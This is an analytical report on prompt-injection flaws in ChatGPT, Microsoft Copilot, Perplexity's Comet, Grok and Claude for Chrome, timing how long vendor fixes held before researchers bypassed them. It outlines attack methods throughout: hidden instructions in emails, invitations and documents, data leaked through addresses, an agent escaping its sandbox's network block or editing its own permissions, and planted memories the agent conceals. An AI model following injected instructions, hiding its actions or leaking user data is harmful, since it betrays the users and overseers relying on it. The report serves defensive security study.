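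When Check Point published its findings, Lockdown Mode had lasted about nine months from its announcement for organisations and five from its arrival on personal accounts. Check Point's method used another feature of the application, as ShadowLeak had, rather than getting a bad address past the link check. A week earlier, Parameter Labs had described a flaw in the same preview feature that let an attacker take over a user's account through a shared chat. Check Point says the two flaws are separate, so fixing one would not necessarily have fixed the other.

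## What happened after fixes to Copilot, Comet and Grok?

ChatGPT's record mostly concerns one kind of restriction and the ways around it. The records of Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity's Comet are more mixed. In some cases, researchers got an attack working again after the vendor had fixed it. In others, someone found a new flaw in the same product. A new flaw shows that the product was still vulnerable, but the earlier fix may have been working as intended.

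Copilot is the name of several products. Copilot Personal is the free consumer version, and Microsoft 365 Copilot is the workplace version, which can use an organisation's emails, files and chats. A fix to one may not protect users of the other.

### Copilot for Word

Håkon Måløy, who writes a Norwegian blog on machine learning, kept an unusually complete record of retesting a fix. His *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot for Word, which can draft or edit a document using other documents as sources. If a source contains hidden instructions, Copilot may follow them and change the draft. It may also copy them into the new document, which can then spread the attack when someone uses it as a source. Security researchers call an attack that copies itself this way a worm.

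Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The employee uses it to draft a financial report, and Copilot alters the company's own figures. A colleague later bases another report on the first one, and Copilot alters that too. By then the attack no longer depends on the website or the original document. It also sends nothing to the attacker, so the link restrictions that vendors use against data theft wouldn't stop it.

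Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos and the exact text he had used. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. Its first fix went live on 3 April with a new editing feature, Edit with Copilot. On 9 April Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked. The same day he wrote new instructions with a different task, manipulating financial figures, and the attack succeeded again.

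Whatever the new feature did, it stopped the text Microsoft had received but not another with a different purpose. Måløy reported the second successful attack separately, and Microsoft opened a new case the next day. Anyone counting only Microsoft's case files would therefore see two flaws and no failed fix.

The second fix took until 14 July, more than three months later. Microsoft moved the feature to a newer model, GPT-5.5, so this is a test of trained resistance rather than a restriction. On 15 July Måløy repeated the attack on GPT-5.6, the newest model available, and the instructions again spread to new documents. Although this was not the model Microsoft had just installed, the result still counts against the fix, because newer models are supposed to resist injections better and the attack worked on one newer than GPT-5.5. Måløy concluded that neither fix closed off this class of attack.

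Måløy published on 28 July. Judged by that date, the April fix lasted 116 days and the July fix lasted 14. But he had bypassed the April fix after six days and the July fix after one, and the six days may only reflect when he tested it.

Much of the difference comes from how researchers and vendors arrange disclosure. Måløy originally gave Microsoft 90 days, but he agreed to two extensions, at least one at Microsoft's request, and waited 144 days. If he had published after 90 days, the April fix would have lasted about two months on the public record, even though the fix itself would have been the same.

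The attack still worked when he published, with all of Microsoft's mitigations in place, unlike the attacks in the first two parts of his series, which concerned Copilot's memory and instructions in emails. He therefore described only the general class of attack and left out the working text. He published anyway on the grounds that organisations can't reduce a risk they don't know about and that many already work with documents in this way.

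Måløy advises people to treat documents from outside as untrusted, review them before giving them to Copilot, and check Copilot's output before sharing it. This is sensible but demanding, because a reader may not notice the hidden instructions. Checking figures against the original accounts would probably catch more, but people may not have time to do it.

### Links that open Copilot with a prompt

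The security company Varonis disclosed three other Copilot flaws in 2026, and each began with a click on a link. Some links open an assistant with a question already filled in. If an attacker writes the question, the assistant may treat it as the user's own request. All three flaws depended on this confusion, according to *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (Kantra, 2026). Role tags help little here because the attacker's text arrives where the user's words belong.

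Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal that needed only one click on a genuine Microsoft link to start. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history, and that the attack kept running after the user had closed the chat. According to Red Hot Cyber, Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft released a fix on 13 January 2026, about four and a half months later.

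Copilot already had protections meant to stop it from leaking data through web addresses. In the Reprompt attack, Varonis got past them by having Copilot make the same request twice. There is no sign that Microsoft had added these protections in response to an earlier report, and without a start date nobody can say how long they had worked.

The second flaw, CoSnitch, was in the same product. Varonis reported it in December 2025, while Microsoft was still working on Reprompt, so the researchers can't have designed it to get around the January fix. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that it combined three weaknesses:

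- A link could make Copilot run the attacker's prompt immediately, without the user pressing a key.
- That prompt could collect data from connected accounts, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and send it out in a web address.
- A web page that Copilot summarised could write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory.

The instructions in memory stayed there until the user found and deleted them. Changing a password or signing out made no difference.

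Varonis found the first weakness by asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt by itself. Copilot's refusals included technical explanations, and in one of them it named an undocumented setting and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. When the researchers tried the setting, it worked.

It is safer to class CoSnitch as a new flaw with the same entry point as Reprompt than as a bypass of an earlier fix. If Copilot's explanation was accurate, Microsoft had already tried to switch the setting off, and CoSnitch defeated that fix. But a model can be wrong about the product it runs in, and the setting still worked, which is a reason to doubt at least part of the explanation. CoSnitch was published seven months after the January fix for Reprompt. That would be how long the January fix lasted if CoSnitch still worked after it, but Varonis does not report retesting it then.

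Microsoft released its final patches for CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, eight months after the report. Microsoft's security advisory (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Users may have had some protection before August. WinFuture's *Microsoft Copilot verrät Hackern selbst eine eigene Schwachstelle* (2026) reports that Microsoft first disabled text entry through links. Kantra calls the August patch a "final fix", which also suggests an earlier step.

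The date of that step is uncertain. Another article called *CoSnitch* (2026) mentions a quiet partial fix in February, but it gives no source for the date and names the wrong version of Copilot. Varonis mentions only the August patches. A partial fix seems likely, and February is possible but unconfirmed. Depending on the date, one malicious link could expose a user's accounts for about two months after the report or for about eight. Even then, blocking text in links would not have stopped a web page from writing to Copilot's memory, because exploiting that weakness required only a request for a summary.

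SearchLeak, the third flaw, affected the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*, it could also have exposed passwords, access codes and calendar entries. The instructions again arrived in a link. Futurism reported that the data left through Bing, Microsoft's own search engine, which Copilot's restrictions treated as a trusted site. ChatGPT's link check once had a similar weakness.

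Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published its findings, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. SearchLeak was a new flaw and did not defeat Microsoft's earlier fix for Reprompt in the consumer version of Copilot. But it shows that Microsoft fixed prompt injection through links one product at a time, as OpenAI had done with its ChatGPT apps.

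### Unread emails and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Zero-click attacks, in which the victim doesn't have to open an email or follow a link, have a longer history in the workplace version of Copilot. Aim Security reported one such attack, EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into a web address. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says that Aim gave Microsoft several versions of the attack.

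Aim withheld the details until Microsoft had dealt with the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Willison (2025), commenting on the disclosure on 11 June 2025, wrote that the fix had rolled out. A reposted news report dates the fix to May. Microsoft therefore took between four and five months to fix the flaw.

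The same team, which Cato Networks acquired in September 2025, returned to Copilot the following year. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. All three began with an unread email, but the data left in different ways, which Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes:

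- Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it on when it fetched the image.
- Copilot saved an office document or PDF with the data inside a link, and Microsoft's own background processing later sent it out.
- Copilot ran program code that sent the data directly to the attacker's server.

The last of these attacks should have been impossible, because Copilot runs code in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got around the block. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft had documented this block, so customers had some reason to rely on it. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions stopped none of the three attacks.

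Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft rated the code route critical and closed it first, on 17 September, four to seven weeks after the report. It closed the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, roughly 12 to 16 weeks after they were reported. All three fixes were on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install.

| Flaw | Product | Reported | Fixed | Time to fix |
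|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May or early June 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 4½ months |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026, probably with an earlier partial fix | 8 months |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | — | early June 2026 | — |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | 1 to 4 months |

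It is unclear whether ReLeak defeated the fix for EchoLeak. With EchoLeak in 2025, a stranger's email could make Copilot leak a company's data while the user did nothing unusual, and ReLeak achieved the same result. By that measure, the EchoLeak fix lasted about 18 months, longer than any of ChatGPT's link restrictions.

Microsoft may well have closed every route that Aim reported in 2025. Faisal explains that Copilot has since gained abilities and that each one became another way for data to leave. It is therefore also reasonable to see the document and code routes as new flaws that came with new features and that the 2025 fix was never meant to cover. This distinction matters for judging the quality of the original fix, but it matters little to a company deciding whether to connect Copilot to its email.

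The image route may have bypassed Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak, because both attacks used Bing to send data out. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June, and Cato reported the image route no more than about 11 weeks later. If the image route did bypass the June fix, that fix lasted about six months, measured to publication. It may instead have used a part of Bing that the fix didn't touch.

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato and Varonis sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about AI assistants. Their reports are still good evidence that the attacks worked, since Microsoft fixed the flaws, but weaker evidence of how much danger users were in. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used CoSnitch in a real attack, and Cato knew of no real attacks using ReLeak.

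### Comet and instructions in web pages

Comet can act for its user on websites where the user is already signed in, so an injection on one page may affect accounts on others. The browser company Brave examined it in July 2025, while building a similar assistant. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet gave the model part of a web page without distinguishing the page's text from the user's instructions. In their demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion. A hidden comment there made Comet collect the information needed to take over the user's Perplexity account, then post that information in a public reply.

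Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it on 27 July and made a first fix the same day. On 28 July Brave retested, found the fix incomplete and sent Perplexity more details. Its final test, on 13 August, suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published a week later.

Brave then tested again and added a note to its post saying that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem a second time. Neither the note nor the change that made the attack appear fixed in August has a date, so it's impossible to measure how long the second fix lasted. Brave's first retest, one day after the first fix, found it incomplete, so that fix may never have fully worked. The public could read about this 24 days after the fix.

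Brave's mistake on 13 August is understandable, because a failed attack may only mean that the tester didn't try the right variation. One successful attack proves that a fix is incomplete, so researchers are more reliable when they say a vendor hasn't fixed something than when they say it has. Readers of the first version of Brave's post would have counted Comet as repaired.

Perplexity released a fix two days after the report. Brave competes with Perplexity, so its account of the problem calls for some caution, though Brave's own timeline shows how quickly Perplexity responded. Brave's later screenshot attack on Comet reached the model through an image, so a fix that separated a page's text from the user's request might not have affected it.

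### Comet and local files

The second Comet case involved files on the user's own computer. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that began when the user asked Comet to accept an ordinary-looking calendar invitation. Instructions in the invitation led Comet to a website, where further instructions told it to find a private file and send the contents to the attacker. When Comet did this in the background, the user saw no warning. In another version, a warning appeared only after Comet had sent the data.

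Browsers normally open local files when their users ask. In Comet, the model decided whether the user's task required opening one. Zenity's invitation led the model to treat opening files as part of accepting the meeting. Zenity got past Perplexity's guardrails against injections by repeatedly revising the invitation on accounts it controlled. Zenity notes that a real attacker could rehearse in the same way and then need only one attempt against the victim, although the practice would also give the vendor a chance to notice.

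Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025. Perplexity responded much more slowly than it had to Brave. In early December it acknowledged the flaw and told Zenity that it was working on a fix. The two companies met later that month to discuss remedies. Perplexity reproduced the attack and classified it as critical. The first fix arrived on 23 January 2026, three months after the report.

Zenity had checked the first patch by 27 January. Comet no longer opened local files in the way the original attack required, but it still opened them if the request took a different form. Perplexity began work on this the day Zenity reported it and issued a second patch on 11 February. Zenity confirmed on 13 February that the second patch worked.

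Zenity describes the final fix as a hard boundary in the browser's code. Users can still open their own files in Comet, but the agent can't, whatever its instructions are. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. Zenity considers that a softer protection and credits mostly the hard boundary. It praises Perplexity for treating its own agent as untrusted instead of leaving the decision to the model.

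Zenity found the bypass four days after the January fix. It extended its deadline from 90 to 120 days so that Perplexity could finish, and published only after confirming that the second patch stopped the bypass. Measured by public disclosure, the January fix lasted at least three weeks.

The block only stops Comet from opening local files. An invitation could still mislead Comet about what the user wanted and lead it to do something else. Zenity presents the attack as one of a family that affects AI browsers from several vendors, and at the end of its post it promised to describe another attack on Comet, involving passwords.

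Perplexity responded to Brave's report on Comet with a fix within two days, but the fix failed its first retest. The local-file block took 114 days from report to confirmation and also failed its first retest, but Perplexity could close that hole in about two weeks because it knew exactly what the block had to prevent. A fix for the flaw Brave reported is much harder to define, since Comet has to use the text of a web page to summarise it while ignoring any instructions the text contains.

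### Grok

In June 2026, researchers reported that disguised instructions could get past the scan Grok used to catch injections in outside content. The attack still worked in August, one to three months after the report. No effective fix had arrived by then, so it isn't possible to measure how long one lasted.

Any comparison that begins on the day a fix went live leaves out cases like this one and the months that Copilot's users spent waiting for a fix.

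## Why do narrow restrictions get bypassed?

Restrictions fail partly because of how language models process text, which vendors can do little about. They also fail because of gaps in ordinary software, which a vendor can usually close for good once it finds them.

### Rules that miss the harm

A rule may target the reported attack instead of the harm it did. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI banned ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, but Radware then caused the same leak with addresses that ChatGPT opened unchanged. Vendors have a practical reason to write rules like this, because a researcher's report comes with a working example and engineers can confirm that the example now fails. They have no equally simple test for whether private data can still leak another way.

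Any rule that depends on recognising an attack also has to recognise rewordings of it, and the same request can be worded in countless ways. Copilot for Word stopped following the text Håkon Måløy had sent to Microsoft, but it followed new text he wrote on the day he confirmed the fix.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference wording can make in attacks on personal agents, which are assistants that run continuously and keep a memory between conversations. Each test used one email to try to plant a false memory. The attempt succeeded only if the agent stored the memory, gave no sign of it in its reply and later acted on it. Five stock phrasings from earlier research failed in all 56 test cases against both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team then trained a model to write the emails. When the agents checked mail in the background,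 the new emails succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases against GPT-5.4 and 71.4 percent against Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates may not apply to current products, but they show that a model can refuse every familiar version of a request and still accept an unfamiliar one.

A check may also examine content in one form while the model interprets it in another. When an assistant fetches an email, the software gives the model a record with separate fields for the sender and the body. The mail service fills in the sender, so that field is fairly reliable, but a stranger can write anything in the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a message body that a model mistook for a second email from somebody else, even though the software correctly treated the text as part of one message.

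A language model judges structure by likelihood, so it can mistake text that resembles the start of a new email for a real one, whereas a database accepts only exact syntax. The false email needn't contain any instruction, and if it doesn't, a defence that looks for instructions will find nothing. Against the best agent defences that Choi and colleagues tested, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time, while injected false data succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the problems the team reported in their agents.

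### Gaps in the surrounding software

Lists of permitted sites fail when an attacker can receive data through one of those sites. ChatGPT's first link check allowed links to a storage service on which an attacker could open an account. Johann Rehberger published a similar finding in August 2025, which Willison summarises in *The Summer of Johann*. OpenAI had suggested a list of permitted sites for its coding agent, Codex, so that the agent could download common software components. The list included a cloud provider's domain on which anyone can rent a server. The provider doesn't control what its customers do there, though the domain probably looked safe because it belongs to a large company.

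Some restrictions block only one way of reaching a dangerous combination of features. OpenAI tried to keep attackers from combining ChatGPT's memory with its connectors, because a stored instruction could then affect a user's accounts in every later chat. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, it could not use its memory in the same chat. In September 2025, Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and a connector afterwards.

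New products may lack a protection altogether, so an attacker has no check to bypass. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in January 2026 with a weakness that had been public since October 2025, according to Breached.company. Cowork was one of four AI products in which researchers disclosed data leaks between 7 and 15 January.

Anyone with an ordinary account can also test attacks on a live product many times, while the vendor may take months to change it. Zenity revised its calendar invitation on its own accounts until Comet followed its instructions, and Perplexity's first fix came three months after the report. If each new wording has a 1 percent chance of getting past a check and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from failures should do better.

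An attacker may not need the live product to refine an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested their attacks on a local imitation of the agents they were targeting. On average, a change that improved results against the imitation had a more than 90 percent chance of improving them against the real agents too.

### If content can persuade the model

There is also a more general reason to expect bypasses to continue, whatever vendors do about individual gaps. An assistant has to process outside content to be useful. If an attacker can use that content to steer the model, they can choose any action the assistant has permission to take, so blocking one action still leaves the others available.

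A narrow restriction can leave an attacker many other options. In August 2026, Notebookcheck described Zenity's demonstration against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The attack needed one prepared email and an everyday request to summarise the inbox. It extracted the contents of the user's Gmail, shared their entire Google Drive with the attacker and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts, even in the mode in which Claude asks before acting. A rule against any one of these actions would have left the others available.

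An agent can also bypass a restriction that works well on people and websites. Browsers limit one website's access to another's data, so a person has to copy a bank account number to move it between tabs. An agent can do the copying, and a hostile page can include instructions to do so. Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven AI browsers and found that the browsers interacted with this rule in different ways. They concluded that agents with nearly a person's level of access fall for tricks that people generally wouldn't.

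The problem is most serious when a permitted action can change the restriction itself. Willison notes that in several of Rehberger's attacks on coding agents, the agent used its permission to write files to edit its own settings and add more dangerous tools to its list of permitted ones. Poireault reports that Pillar Security researcher Ariel Fogel has seen a similar problem with sandboxes, in which an agent's output redefined the boundaries meant to contain it.

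Even if an injection survives, the attacker wants a particular result, and only some actions lead to it. If a restriction removes all of those actions, the attack fails even if the model is completely persuaded. For example, Comet's agent can no longer open local files, however convincing a calendar invitation is. An assistant that can only write summaries might recommend the wrong flour after reading the bread page, but it can't send bank statements to a stranger.

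A restriction is likely to hold better when fewer routes lead to the harm and the vendor can list them all. A browser can open a local file in a limited number of ways, but data can leave an assistant by many routes, and new features add more. Some harms require no action beyond the assistant's answer. If an attacker wants the user to believe something false, the assistant only has to say it, and a vendor can't block answers.

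Zhang and colleagues also found that a successful injection doesn't guarantee a successful attack. In one test, a cautious user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. On the agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, this request reduced the rate at which the emails planted the false memory from 95 to 68 percent. The full attack, which required the agent to hide what it had done, fell from 75 to about 2 percent. But the false memory still affected the agent's later behaviour in 48 percent of cases, so the request helps only users who pay attention to the report and delete the memory.

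### The case for narrow fixes

Vendors know that narrow fixes leave other routes open, but releasing them can still be reasonable. Once a working attack is public, people with little skill can copy it. A narrow rule stops the copies while engineers design something better. It can also be ready quickly. Perplexity changed Comet two days after Brave's report. That fix was incomplete, but releasing an incomplete fix in two days may protect more people than waiting three months for a thorough one.

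A fix can make attacks harder even if someone later bypasses it. OpenAI's rule against changing addresses forced Radware to extract data in small pieces, and each added step is another chance for the attack to fail or be noticed. This advantage shrinks once an attacker has automated the extra work.

OpenAI also argues that a narrow rule can be easier to reason about. Whether an exact address is already public has a yes or no answer, while a site's reputation is a matter of judgement. OpenAI treats its check as one layer of protection among several. The case for layers is good if they fail for different reasons, but weaker if, for example, a scanner and a trained model both miss the same politely worded email.

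A stricter rule would often stop more attacks, but it would also break ordinary tasks, because attackers and users want many of the same features. For example, a rule might let an assistant open only addresses that are already in a public index. A parcel-tracking link may contain an order number, and a link to a shared document may contain a code that only the invited people have. A public index shouldn't include either link, so the assistant would refuse to open them. The software would have trouble telling these links from a leak, since each is an unpublished address containing private information.

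An assistant can't ignore every instruction in outside content, because users ask it to act on instructions that someone else wrote. They ask it to install a program according to its manual, fill in a form according to its notes, or do whatever a manager requests in an email. The main difference between an injection in that email and the manager's real request is whether the user would want the assistant to follow it, and the assistant often has to guess.

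Warnings are the usual compromise, but even an accurate check can produce too many. Suppose an assistant opens 100 links a day for a user, and only one link in a year is malicious. If the check wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless links, the user will see about 365 false warnings a year and at most one real one. If people respond by approving everything, as OpenAI fears, making the rule stricter to catch the one malicious link could make users less careful.

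### Four attacks in July 2026

In July 2026, four research teams published findings about AI agents within about ten days. The findings concerned a browser extension, an agent's memory, a poisoned model and connectors that change after users approve them. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argued that all four teams had exposed the same flaw.

The first was another attack on Claude for Chrome, following one called ClaudeBleed. The security company LayerX had found that any other browser extension able to run code on Anthropic's website could give Claude commands. LayerX reported this on 27 April and Anthropic released a partial fix on 6 May, according to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack victims’*. According to Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data*, the fix added checks to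 the extension's standard mode but not its privileged mode, and a hostile extension could switch to the privileged mode without the user's permission.

In May Anthropic also limited outside commands to an allowlist of nine tasks. The Hacker News (2026) calls this "a real improvement" because other extensions could no longer write Claude's instructions. But three of the nine tasks involve the user's email, documents and calendar, and Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person or a program had clicked the button that starts them. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says the allowlist changed what could be asked but not who could ask.

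Manifold Security reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". On 7 July, eight releases later, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged, and a week after that there was still no patch. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in a mode called "Act without asking", the task ran silently. Malwarebytes advised people to turn that mode off and to consider disabling the extension on computers with sensitive mail or business accounts.

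Manifold classes the forged click as indirect prompt injection, but the attack doesn't depend on getting the model to follow an attacker's text, because the instructions are Anthropic's own. The Hacker News reports that it works with whichever Claude model the user has chosen. The flaw is that the extension accepts clicks made by programs as if the user had made them. Manifold suggested a one-line correction that would reject such clicks, but no one has a comparable fix for prompt injection in general.

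The memory attack appears to be the one by Zhang and colleagues, and it fits the argument about persuasion well. A stranger's email persuades the agent to store a false statement, which the agent later treats as fact. A better rule about links or buttons would not have prevented this.

A poisoned model is a different kind of problem because the attacker changes the model before anyone uses it. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reports that a researcher compromised an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and modify, in about an hour for under $100. Scanning web pages and emails would miss the change, but limits on what the assistant can do might still contain some of the harm.

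All four findings involve trust in something that nobody had verified, whether a click, a memory, a model's files or a connector's current abilities. This pattern may help people decide how much access to give an agent, but it is too general to count as a single cause because no single remedy follows from it. For example, a model that never obeyed a stranger's text would resist the memory attack but still receive forged clicks. Checking the clicks would protect Claude for Chrome but not an agent with a false memory.

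The connector finding came from a measurement study that involved no attack. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors already live on the two assistants from mid-May to the end of June. The figure in the title combines changes across all of them, so an individual connector changed much less often. For 63 percent of the connectors, the study recorded no change to capabilities or permissions. PromptArmor sells monitoring of such changes, so it has a reason to choose a dramatic number.

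Connector changes are still a concern for anyone who relies on a fixed rule. In those six weeks, 931 connectors changed, and users rarely received a notice or a new request for consent. Existing connectors gained 1,686 tools, with Dropbox's going from 8 to 24. Another 21 connectors, previously read-only, gained the ability to create, edit or delete data, and in some cases to send emails. A further 283 began adding their own instructions to the model's input. A restriction that covered every way for data to leave a connected account in mid-May could have had gaps by the end of June, even if no one had attacked it.

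## What does the public record show about how long fixes last?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how long after release prompt injection fixes are bypassed. Nobody seems to retest patched assistants on a regular schedule and publish the results, either. But researchers have studied related questions, and the ChatGPT, Copilot and Comet cases have enough dates for a rough calculation.

### The nearest studies

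The closest work concerns incomplete fixes. In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) tested security patches in four open-source frameworks for building AI agents. One of them, PraisonAI, could load code through more than one part. Its developers patched the part named in a report, and the reported attack failed on version 4.6.31. But Garware reached the same harmful result on that version through a neighbouring part that the patch had missed. The developers closed the gap in version 4.6.32, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists the gap as a bypass of the earlier patch.

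In each run, Garware also tried an authorised action that should succeed. If both the attack and the authorised action failed, the result was inconclusive, because software that refuses everything would otherwise look fixed. Anyone retesting an assistant could use the same control, since an attack may fail only because the assistant couldn't open web pages that day.

Garware counted versions rather than days and found only one such case in a hand-picked sample, so the study gives no failure rate. But it shows that the start dates of fixes can be unreliable even when anyone can download the old versions. The advisory for PraisonAI lists 4.5.139 as the fixed version, but the protective code first appears in 4.5.140. For CrewAI, another framework, outside databases implied that every release after a certain point was safe, but Garware found a later release that was still vulnerable. Outsiders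 can't check old versions of ChatGPT or Copilot this way.

*SkillSecurer* (2026) retested patches to agent skills, which are packages of instructions for performing a task. Attacks worked in 13 of 30 combinations of model and skill before patching and in 3 of 30 afterwards. In one of those three, the patch required the model to show a warning and wait for the user's agreement, but the model went ahead without doing so. In the other two, the new warning was in a troubleshooting section that the model never reached, so none of the three failures was caused by the passage of time.

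The only tests repeated over months are of jailbreaks on old models. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) retried a set of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Most became less effective on GPT-3.5 as OpenAI updated it, often without release notes, but a few automated methods kept working about as well. Updates can also reduce resistance. In *Robustness Over Time* (2023), GPT-3.5 version 1106 resisted jailbreaks best, and the later version 0125 did worse. This is the closest published evidence that a model update can undo a protection, and nobody seems to have shown the same for a prompt injection fix in a live assistant.

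Better evidence may come from the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), where 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The organisers plan regular updates, which could show whether models are becoming more or less resistant, but not whether a particular fix has held. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) measures how long injections stay on web pages, rather than how long fixes last, by checking archived copies of the pages from three, six and twelve months earlier.

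### Sixteen fixes with dates

The table lists fixes in the three products as of 5 December 2026. It includes only fixes whose start date is known to within a few weeks. The "days until public" column gives each fix's durability. A separate column gives the time until a researcher found or reported the bypass, which is often much shorter. For fixes dated only to "early August" or "early June", the calculation uses the fifth of the month.

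| Fix | Live | Bypass found | Days until found | Days until public | What got past the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: first link check | by 21 December 2023 | same day | 0 | 0 | Weaker variant |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak | by 11 June 2025 | 29 July 2026 | about 413 | about 540 | Unread email again, new ways out |
| Comet: instructions in web pages | 27 July 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 1 | 24 | Not specified |
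| ChatGPT: ban on changing addresses | early August 2025 | 26 September 2025 | about 52 | about 156 | Variant |
| Comet: first block on local files | 23 January 2026 | 27 January 2026 | 4 | at least 21 | Variant |
| Copilot for Word: new editing feature | 3 April 2026 | 9 April 2026 | 6 | 116 | Variant |
| Copilot for Word: newer model | 14 July 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 1 | 14 | Same attack, on a still newer model |
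| ChatGPT: public addresses only | 16 December 2025 | none known | — | still standing after 354 days | — |
| Copilot Personal: Reprompt | 13 January 2026 | none known | — | still standing after 326 days | — |
| Comet: second block on local files | 11 February 2026 | none known | — | still standing after 297 days | — |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: SearchLeak | early June 2026 | none known | — | still standing after about 183 days | — |
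| Copilot Personal: CoSnitch | 18 August 2026 | none known | — | still standing after 109 days | — |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: ReLeak, program code | 17 September 2026 | none known | — | still standing after 79 days | — |
| ChatGPT: preview window | 18 September 2026 | none known | — | still standing after 78 days | — |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: ReLeak, documents | 11 November 2026 | none known | — | still standing after 24 days | — |
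| Microsoft 365 Copilot: ReLeak, images | 15 November 2026 | none known | — | still standing after 20 days | — |

The table leaves out several cases. Perplexity's August 2025 repair of Comet failed, but Chaikin and Sahib did not date the update to their post that reported this. ChatGPT's tightened link check of August 2025 has no firm start or end date. Grok had no working fix to time, since Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that the attack still succeeded on 19 August. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and Anthropic's ban on constructed addresses were released as product features, not repairs. The copy of the link check that OpenAI added to its Mac app has no separate row because a leak past that check was already public.

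Three of the fixes marked as standing may not have held. A request that Yang and colleagues logged in February 2026 may have got past ChatGPT's rule about public addresses. CoSnitch may have kept working after Microsoft's fix for Reprompt, and one of the ReLeak attacks may have bypassed the fix for SearchLeak. In each case, the published evidence doesn't show whether the fix was in place and covered the route the attack used.

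The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes a malicious browser extension that could take over AI features in five products, with access to files in some demonstrations. This doesn't count here as a bypass of Comet's second file block, because the user has to install the extension first, which makes it a different attack from text planted in a calendar invitation.

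### How long the fixes lasted

Seven fixes can be timed from release to bypass. They lasted 0, 14, at least 21, 24, 116, about 156 and about 540 days before a bypass became public. The median is 24 days, or slightly more if Zenity published its findings on Comet after day 24. Measured instead to the day someone found the bypass, the intervals are 0, 1, 1, 4, 6, 52 and 413 days, with a median of 4.

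These medians depend heavily on what counts as a failure. ChatGPT's first link check is counted as lasting zero days because Johann Rehberger got a few characters past it on the morning it appeared. Nine of his 36 test images still loaded, according to Embrace The Red. If only large leaks count, that fix lasted about 355 days, and the median for all seven fixes rises from 24 days to 116.

A more serious problem is that this calculation uses only fixes that have already failed. The median leaves out a fix from January that still works but includes one that failed within two weeks, so fixes in general look shorter-lived than they are, especially when many of them are recent.

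One simple correction is to take all the fixes that went live at least 100 days ago and count how many lasted 100 days. Three of the seven fixes with a completed interval did. Five fixes that still stand are also at least 100 days old, and including them raises the proportion from three of seven (43 percent) to eight of twelve (67 percent).

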